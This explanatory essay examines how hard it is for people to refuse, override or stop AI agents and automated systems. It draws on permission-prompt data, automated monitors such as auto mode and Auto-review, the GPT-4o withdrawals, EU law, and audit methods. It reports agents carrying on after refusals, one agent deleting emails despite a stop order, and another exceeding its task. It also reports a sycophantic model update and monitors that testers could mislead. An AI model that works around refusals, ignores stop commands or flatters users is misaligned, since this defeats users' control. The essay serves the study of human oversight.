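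Refusing an agent's request takes no more effort on screen than approving it, so the friction comes from the work that follows. Suppose an agent asks to install a software package that the user doesn't want. If she refuses, she may spend three minutes explaining which package to use and reading the new attempt. If she could remove the unwanted package in only two minutes, approving it would save her time. An agent can therefore overstep in small ways even when the user notices.

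An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex stopped asking but carried on, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Often the user objects only to one command and wants the agent to find another way. But someone who refuses access to a password file may also mean that the agent should not get the password anywhere else. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to refuse an action and to rule out a whole approach.

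Reading the prompts usually takes more effort than refusing the bad ones. Suppose each prompt takes ten seconds to read, one command in 200 is harmful, and refusing it and redirecting the agent takes three minutes. The user then spends about 33 minutes reading for each harmful command found. Under the earlier condition for checking, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if a harmful command would set the user back more than about 36 minutes. Making refusals effortless would lower that threshold only to about 33 minutes, so it would barely change the user's incentive to read.

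The prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. How users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had approved actions automatically and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will delete.

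### How often users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Like a high override rate, a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most requests may be harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse it. A plan probably needs changing far more often than a single command does, and rejecting it early wastes little work. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read, 39% of plans need changing, and rejecting one takes three minutes. Reading plans then saves time on average if a bad plan would waste more than about eight minutes.

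Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that about half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python script to run, which is nearly as permissive as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found similar rules among Codex users at OpenAI. One person had permanently approved a command that starts a second Codex agent with the checks switched off.

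People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study of millions of interactions, found that new users let Claude Code run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

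The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as small, and it may be weak evidence of vigilance. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while users who let it run have to interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore rise if users simply switched from approving each step to letting the agent run. Interrupting also requires users to notice the problem without being prompted. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and users only had to answer when it did.

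In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring (respondents could choose both). A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true proportion who have become less careful may well be higher.

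### Replacing the prompts

Developers now use a second AI system to answer many of the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on individual and team plans. An automated check allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user.

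OpenAI had released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Without Auto-review, the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. It approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found an acceptable alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

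Both companies argue that frequent prompts make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch to full access, where nothing on the computer enforces a boundary, or approve commands they do not understand. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the coding tool Cursor, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. The companies also have a commercial reason to remove interruptions. Anthropic says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although heavier users may be more likely to adopt auto mode.

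Anthropic tested the safety argument with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Testers caught only six of the 116 cases the check missed, so adding their review to the check would have achieved very little. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

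The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so developers protecting their own work might read more carefully. Still, the decline within sessions fits the companies' account of fatigue, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that developers could do much better than the testers and still not match the check.

A careful reviewer may be worse off with the change. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In these cases, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action, and still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security,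 because testers found ways to mislead it.

Fewer prompts would also help if people gave the remaining ones more attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

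| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user decided on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the user, so these actions made up 70% of the prompts in the second group, compared with 39% in the first. People in the second group were still no better at blocking them than people in the first. The third group could have settled most questions in advance by choosing "allow" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of its unrequested actions. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

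Participants in this simulation did not have to redirect the agent after refusing, so that work cannot explain their approvals. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since most participants in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight and may have welcomed the call. The day was too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts. Part of the third group joined later without random assignment, so that group's result is less reliable.

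The two experiments support removing prompts that people approve without reading, provided that something else checks those actions. They give little reason to expect people to make better decisions on the few prompts that remain. Neither company reports how well users answer those prompts, and someone who has not looked at a task for an hour may first have to work out what the agent was doing.

Automatic checks also create a new kind of override, in which the user overrides the check. Claude Code's check offers no approval button for some categories of blocked action, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This friction protects against mistaken overrides, as a hard stop does in a hospital.

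### Stopping halfway through

The later a user stops an agent after a mistake, the more work has to be redone. Suppose an agent performs a task in ten six-minute steps and makes an error in the second. If the user notices after step eight, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 42 minutes. If she had checked after every third step, she would have noticed after step three and lost only 12 minutes of the agent's work. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end, partly because an early error can force a restart.

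How much the user loses also depends on what the agent has changed. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files in Git, a version-control system, and can return to them with a short command. Git can't recall an email or restore a half-converted customer database, so letting the agent finish a flawed step and then repairing the result may do less damage than stopping it immediately. Permission prompts could show whether an action is reversible, as Salerno and colleagues suggest, so that users know before approving it how hard it would be to change their minds later.

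Undoing an agent's work also requires knowing what it did. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Reverting only the requested project would have left the other changes in place.

Other agents may already have used an agent's output by the time a user stops it. If one agent summarises sales figures, a second uses the summary to order stock and a third writes to suppliers, stopping the first does not cancel the orders or the letters. The user has to trace which of them relied on the wrong figures. Another interviewee said that users could not really see what an agent's subordinate agents were doing. If so, users cannot easily tell which ones to stop.

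Stopping everything can be worse, because it can destroy unrelated work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code once tried to end processes on about 2,000 computing units at once and queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automatic check blocked the attempt. A hurried person with the same access could cause that kind of damage while trying to halt one faulty agent.

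### An emergency brake

Sometimes the instruction to stop has no effect. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Override friction is what a user has to do or give up to stop a system, even one that obeys at once. A system that does not respond to a stop command, or works against one, poses a different problem, because the user has already decided to stop it and made the effort.

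Microsoft's draft code of conduct mainly addresses how its models behave. Microsoft published it in September 2026 to guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to the trade magazine THE Journal.

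Stopping a model could still be disruptive even if it followed this code perfectly. If it were halfway through converting the customer database, it would halt as instructed and leave the engineer with two incompatible halves. The rule on failing tasks could even leave users with more unfinished work, though the model would take fewer unauthorised shortcuts.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies need something like "an emergency brake" so that authorised staff can halt a model at any point in its work (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He wants companies to put the controls outside the model, so that stopping it does not depend on its cooperation. He also says that no important outcome should depend on a single model. That would make the brake less disruptive to use, because work could continue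 on a substitute.

How hard it is to stop an AI system depends largely on who is allowed to do it. On most trains, any passenger can pull the emergency brake, though they may be fined for doing so without good reason. If only a senior manager can stop a company's model, the engineer who first sees the fault has to find and persuade that manager, much as a nurse may need a doctor's approval to depart from an alert. Restricting who can stop the model has a purpose, since one person's mistaken stop could interrupt thousands of other people's work.

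### Two attempts to take back GPT-4o

OpenAI had difficulty withdrawing a model twice in 2025, both times with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April it finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

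OpenAI could act this fast because it had an earlier version ready to serve. Few people had grown used to the update in three days, and many were complaining about it, so the company risked little by removing it. Stopping the update before release had proved harder. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Anyone who wanted to delay the release would have had to argue from an impression against favourable data. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

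The second attempt was also technically simple. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year, and many protested that they had lost a familiar working tool or even a companion. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get it back and acknowledged that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

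| | April 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI withdrew | A three-day-old update | A model in use for over a year |
| Replacement | The previous version of GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Users' reaction | Complaints about the update | Complaints about its removal |
| Outcome | The update stayed withdrawn | GPT-4o returned for paying users |

Whether a replacement is ready therefore explains only part of how hard it is to withdraw a model. In August, OpenAI had a newer model that it considered better, but users had grown used to the old one and attached to it. Such attachments probably deepen with time, so a fault that takes a year to discover could be much harder to act on than one discovered in three days. Flattery may make withdrawal harder still if users become fond of a model because of the same flattery that gives its developer a reason to withdraw it.

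The August protest may have helped OpenAI make a better decision. The company was replacing a product, no emergency required GPT-4o's immediate removal, and the complaints revealed a loss it had overlooked. Restoring the model easily corrected that mistake. Had OpenAI removed GPT-4o because of a serious danger, the same pressure from subscribers would have pushed the company towards restoring something harmful.

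OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, most users had moved to newer models, and OpenAI said only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

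## How can anyone tell whether a power to override is real?

OpenAI showed that it could withdraw GPT-4o by doing so. Most reviewers' powers are harder to judge from outside. A nurse or benefits official who rarely overrides a system may have no reason to, or may have good reasons but be afraid to. The difference matters legally because several laws restrict automated decisions less, or not at all, when a person takes a genuine part in them.

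### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
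- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, or decide not to use it
- stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article does not specify how much effort an override may take. The Home Office's IPIC tool, for example, requires officials to write a paragraph each time they reject a recommendation, but they can still reject it. The last item comes closest to addressing override friction, because a system that halts in a safe state leaves less to sort out afterwards.

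The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so one person's doubt is enough to prevent action. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time and protection from an angry manager. But the article also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, so an employer could argue that workloads are for it to decide. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from an association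 of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. Such a chart can show who may override a system, but it doesn't show how the organisation treats people who do so.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

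### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises. The word "solely" matters here, as it does in the Digital Services Act's rule on complaints, because an organisation can try to escape the article by having a person click a button at the end of the process.

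In two 2023 cases, European courts considered how people used their authority over automated decisions, not just whether they formally had it. In December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on, even though the lender formally decides. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts. Neither court set a minimum time per case or a maximum workload.

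The SCHUFA ruling worried governments as well as lenders. The Dutch government asked the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about the software that picks out tax returns and benefit applications for checking. The authority's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) conditionally allowed automated selection where meaningful human intervention follows. The authority then tried to define "meaningful" in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide that drew on research, court decisions and its staff's experience.

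The Dutch draft covers more than formal authority. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the draft requires reviewers to have the authority to override, and that the regulator warned that time constraints and unclear screens can significantly affect decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final version of July 2025 also requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. Reviewers could hardly consider all those factors if they had only thirty seconds per file.

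The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), treats a decision as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The ICO also examined how more than 30 employers recruit staff. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, employers often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight.

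American rules use similar language. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, but only if high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). California's regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, count a person as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The second requirement implies some minimum amount of time, but the regulations don't specify one.

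None of these rules covers how an override might affect the reviewer's career. A case manager with a target for staying close to an algorithm's prediction could have all the authority that the EU or California requires and still be afraid to use it.

### Conditions for oversight that works

The EDPS considers those pressures in the 2025 briefing that described the Polish job centres. It doesn't interpret the law. Instead, the EDPS asks what makes oversight improve decisions, and concludes that an organisation needs to provide several things besides a button:

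- enough time, which varies with the task, since checking that a picture shows a driver is quicker than judging whether the driver broke the law
- training that includes real examples of the system failing
- working conditions that let people concentrate
- assurance that overriding will have no open or hidden consequences for the person who does it.

Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without reading them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) links this to internal policies and targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

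People may fail to override an AI system because they see nothing to correct, as well as from fear or lack of time. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom saw recommendations from an AI system. One version was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Making it easier to override would not have helped much if they saw nothing wrong with the recommendations.

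The EDPS also warns against using reviewers as scapegoats. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the system produced so many alerts before asking why she failed to act. The briefing draws mainly on individual failures, in which several things usually went wrong together, so it is a good list of what to look for but poor evidence of how much each condition matters.

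### Does a human reviewer protect anyone?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when lawmakers mean well. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Green argues that these policies offer a tempting compromise between governments' desire for the consistency of algorithms and the public's fear of their errors, by permitting the algorithm on condition that a person oversees each decision.

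The compromise fails if the person cannot do the job, and Green finds that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do it reliably. The condition then allows a faulty tool to be used without fixing it, and officials feel reassured because someone is checking. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who made the final decision.

On this account, permission to override an AI system is not enough to improve outcomes, however easy overriding is. People who can't tell good outputs from bad ones will let errors through and also change correct outputs. The bail research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang supports the concern about changing correct outputs, since 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

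Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify in writing why it needs the algorithm and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after winning approval.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators found a system's errors, so they ask what those operators had that others lacked. Their answer is the four conditions from the start of this discussion: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. Border staff using the Home Office's Helios system had a pseudo-option when they sent corrections to a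 team that could no longer change the records.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. On this view, a worker with no working means of intervening is not responsible for the result, whatever her job title. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

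The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither would accept a name on an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Green's demand for evidence before a system goes into use is compatible with the four conditions, which can help determine what the evidence should cover. Friction is a harder problem because it comes in degrees. An official who needs three minutes to reject a recommendation still has causal power, but someone has to observe what she does to find out whether three minutes is too long for her, because a list of conditions can't settle that.

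### Two offices with the same override rate

The obvious thing to look at is the override rate. Here are two invented offices, each with 10,000 recommendations a year and an override rate of 2%:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 190 |
| Mistaken overrides | 20 | 10 |
| Missed errors | 20 (10% of errors) | 810 (81% of errors) |

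Office A has an accurate system that reviewers can override with one click. Office B's system is wrong five times as often, but each override requires a written explanation and a manager's signature, so reviewers object only when they are certain.

Checking whether the overrides were justified would make matters worse, because office B would look better, with 95% of its overrides right compared with 90% in office A. Office B's rate is higher because the added friction has deterred people there from raising all but the safest objections.

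All the missed errors are among the 9,800 recommendations that each office accepted. About 0.2% of the accepted recommendations were wrong in office A and about 8.3% in office B. A random sample of 100 from office B would contain about eight errors, while a sample of the same size from office A would contain none four times out of five. An auditor who could recognise the errors could tell the offices apart within a few days.

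Real override rates are just as ambiguous. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This low override rate may mean that the system is good, that officers defer to it, or some of both. High rates, such as those in the hospitals where doctors dismissed more than 90% of alerts, are no easier to interpret.

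PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator's draft treats the override rate as a starting point for an investigation, which is sensible. A sudden change in the rate can be informative. If office B stopped requiring the signature and its rate doubled the next month while the system stayed the same, the requirement had probably been deterring overrides. Only a review of the additional overrides would show whether deterring them had been a good thing.

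### Planting errors

A more direct test is to insert outputs that are known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security has an established version called Threat Image Projection, in which software adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. The EDPS explains that screeners learn immediately whether they spotted the threat, so the method also trains them. The Dutch draft suggests a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping".

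In some tests, people have failed to override planted errors. When Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into coding sessions, few of its paid testers refused it. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, some of whom saw wrong antidepressant recommendations with simple explanations and then chose treatments significantly less accurately.

A planted error has to be safe. In a benefits office, the software could withdraw the error before a letter went out. A hospital could not risk a false all-clear on a real patient's scan, so it would have to use old or simulated cases.

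The test also needs enough planted errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If reviewers catch 5 of 10, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 19% and 81%. Catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to between 40% and 60%. An office can reach 100 by pooling results across its staff, but it will rarely have enough cases to grade each person fairly.

Testing reviewers with planted errors changes how carefully they review. Planting 100 errors among office A's 10,000 recommendations would raise the share of wrong ones from 2% to about 3%, which gives reviewers more reason to check. If they also knew that managers counted misses, they would have more to lose from each one. An employer may welcome the extra care, but the results would overstate how carefully people review when no test is running. Planted errors also don't measure how often reviewers override correct recommendations.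 To measure that, the office has to include some unusual recommendations that it knows are correct.

A missed planted error does not by itself show that overriding takes too much effort, because the reviewer may not have noticed the error. Anthropic's testers could refuse with one click, so their failures probably had more to do with attention. An office could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly giving half of its reviewers a one-click override for a few weeks. If they corrected 60% of planted errors and colleagues using the usual form corrected 30%, the form would be halving the number of corrections. The trial needs to last weeks because reviewers who expect a long form may stop reading the files.

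### Blind second review

Planted errors may differ from the system's real ones, so an auditor should also look at ordinary cases. The EDPS distinguishes two ways for a second person to check a decision. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both people judge the case independently. Parallel review is the better test, provided the second reviewer doesn't see the system's output either. Otherwise both people may follow the same wrong recommendation, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm it.

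The sample must include cases where people accepted the AI's output. A review of overrides alone, like the hospital chart reviews of dismissed drug alerts, would have made office B look better than it was.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they were right 90% of the time, they would disagree with about 10% of the recommendations that office A accepted and about 17% of those that office B accepted. In office A's cases, the second reviewers would be wrong in nearly all of these disagreements. To detect the difference between the offices reliably, the auditor would need more than 400 cases from each, rather than the 100 that would be enough if the second reviewers were perfect. Having a panel discuss the disputed cases would reduce the number needed.

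Reviewers can supply some of this evidence. For work that is not urgent, the EDPS suggests that they record their own decision before seeing the system's. The record then shows every case where a reviewer first disagreed with the system and then accepted its output, though many of those changes of mind will be good ones.

### Time, outcomes and fear

The time people spend on each case can rule out real review, but it cannot prove it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the program as a check on billing codes for common, low-cost procedures. Even if the denials were correct, the doctors could not have read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A reviewer who takes ten minutes may have spent most of that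 time on something else.

Logs can also help measure part of the friction. If a system records when the reviewer chooses "reject" and when the file closes, the time between the two is roughly how long the paperwork takes her. Comparing total times for accepted and overridden cases would exaggerate the paperwork time, because people think longer about the cases they override. According to the European Commission, the AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those logs will be little help if they omit the reviewer's clicks.

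An auditor can compare what happened after accepted and overridden recommendations, such as how many borrowers defaulted, without relying on anyone's opinion. As in the bail research, some outcomes are missing, because nobody learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. Successful appeals are also an incomplete record, because most people do not appeal. Even so, tracing a few dozen overrides to see whether each decision changed and stayed changed would quickly expose a pseudo-option.

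Fear of overriding the system leaves the least evidence, so someone has to ask reviewers about it. An anonymous survey could ask what they expect to happen if they override the system and it turns out to have been right, and their answers could be compared with the employer's written policy. The nurses' union survey asked whether nurses could override the algorithm, but not what they thought would happen to them if they did so mistakenly.

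A survey of this kind will not identify people like the recruiters and lenders in the European experiments, who may have felt free to override an unfair recommendation but preferred what suited their company.

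## How should the cost of overriding be set?

An office that has tested its reviewers knows whether they tend to override too often or too rarely, and can make overriding harder or easier accordingly. In most of the cases so far, overriding took too much effort or carried too much risk, but a trading error at Citigroup in London shows that it can also take too little effort.

### 711 warnings and one click

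On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The controls the trader encountered were ordinary trading limits and did not involve AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority reported these details when they fined the trader's bank in 2024.

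According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the software responded with a single pop-up listing 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without reading the whole list. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports 65 hard stops among the warnings, so one click dismissed the other 646.

The hard stops blocked $248 billion of the order. Another pop-up then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade and paid about £62 million in fines.

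A missing data feed made the mistake harder to see. The field the trader used to check the order's total value showed −58,000,000, which looked right. The warning about the order's total size showed only a message that the software could not find the figure.

Forcing traders to scroll through all the warnings would have meant 40 screens of text, which they would probably have learned to skip. *the citi fat finger fines and ui design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that traders may already have learned from the pop-up to click through warnings. Both regulators stressed that London had no hard stop on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. That is about 70 times what the London trader meant to sell, so it would rarely have obstructed an ordinary trade, but it would have completely blocked the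 mistaken order. London adopted the same limit 11 days after the error.

### Saving hard stops for the gravest warnings

Hospitals apply the same idea when they sort drug warnings into tiers, as the Harvard-affiliated practices did. This should interrupt clinicians less often and lead them to take the remaining warnings more seriously.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same drug-interaction checking service. One tiered its alerts by severity, with hard stops for the most severe interactions, and the other did not. Across 71,350 alerts in a year, clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered centre and 10% at the other.

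Clinicians complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered centre, where a hard stop prevented them from overriding, and 34% at the other. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because clinicians at both centres could override them. They complied with 29% of these at the tiered centre and 10% at the other. A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that clinicians at the tiered centre were less tired of alerts because they were interrupted less often. But the two centres may differ in other ways, and the compliance rates do not show whether the warnings were right.

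Later work is less encouraging. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that stopped showing interaction alerts unless they were severe. Among orders that triggered only one alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461 over five months, but acceptance rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%. Even that small rise may have come from removing the alerts clinicians accepted least, without any change in how they treated the severe ones. Clinicians paid no more attention to other types of alert, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

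The hospital had reduced the number of alerts but had not made the rest harder to dismiss. The remaining alerts still appeared in the same window, font and colour as every other alert. The number of orders that clinicians cancelled because of an interaction alert also fell, from 398 to 175. The study did not measure harm to patients, so some of the lost cancellations may have been useful.

A review of 39 studies, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found that neither tiering alerts nor asking for a reason appeared to raise acceptance. Only matching alerts to people's roles, for instance by sending some to pharmacists, appeared to raise it. However, the studies measured acceptance in such different ways that the review is weak evidence against tiering.

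The main drawback of tiering is that someone has to decide which warnings are serious. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no consensus on how many levels there should be or what to call them. One expert consulted for the paper argued that an interaction should count as more severe if doctors can easily use another drug instead. Administrators and clinicians may also want different things from an alert. In the interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators called an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians wanted it to improve care.

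Moving an alert to a lower tier may make people stop responding to it. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to prompts that interrupted them than to passive ones.

It may be better to start by repairing or removing the worst alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found that 11 of the 1,500 interruptive alerts at one hospital system accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

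### Judging first, or waiting

A designer can also change when reviewers see the system's output, without changing the override button. If reviewers record their own answer first, they have something to compare with the system's. This also lowers override friction, because their answer is already on the screen and they can keep it without extra work.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before accepting an answer. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals. For each meal, participants were asked to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

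Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with the forcing designs and 49% for people working without AI on the same meals. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

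Across all meals, accuracy in choosing the ingredient was 56% for people who saw the suggestion at once and 57% with forcing. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. With forcing, participants missed fewer of the AI's errors but seem to have rejected more of its correct suggestions, so forcing is most useful where missed errors do more harm than mistaken overrides.

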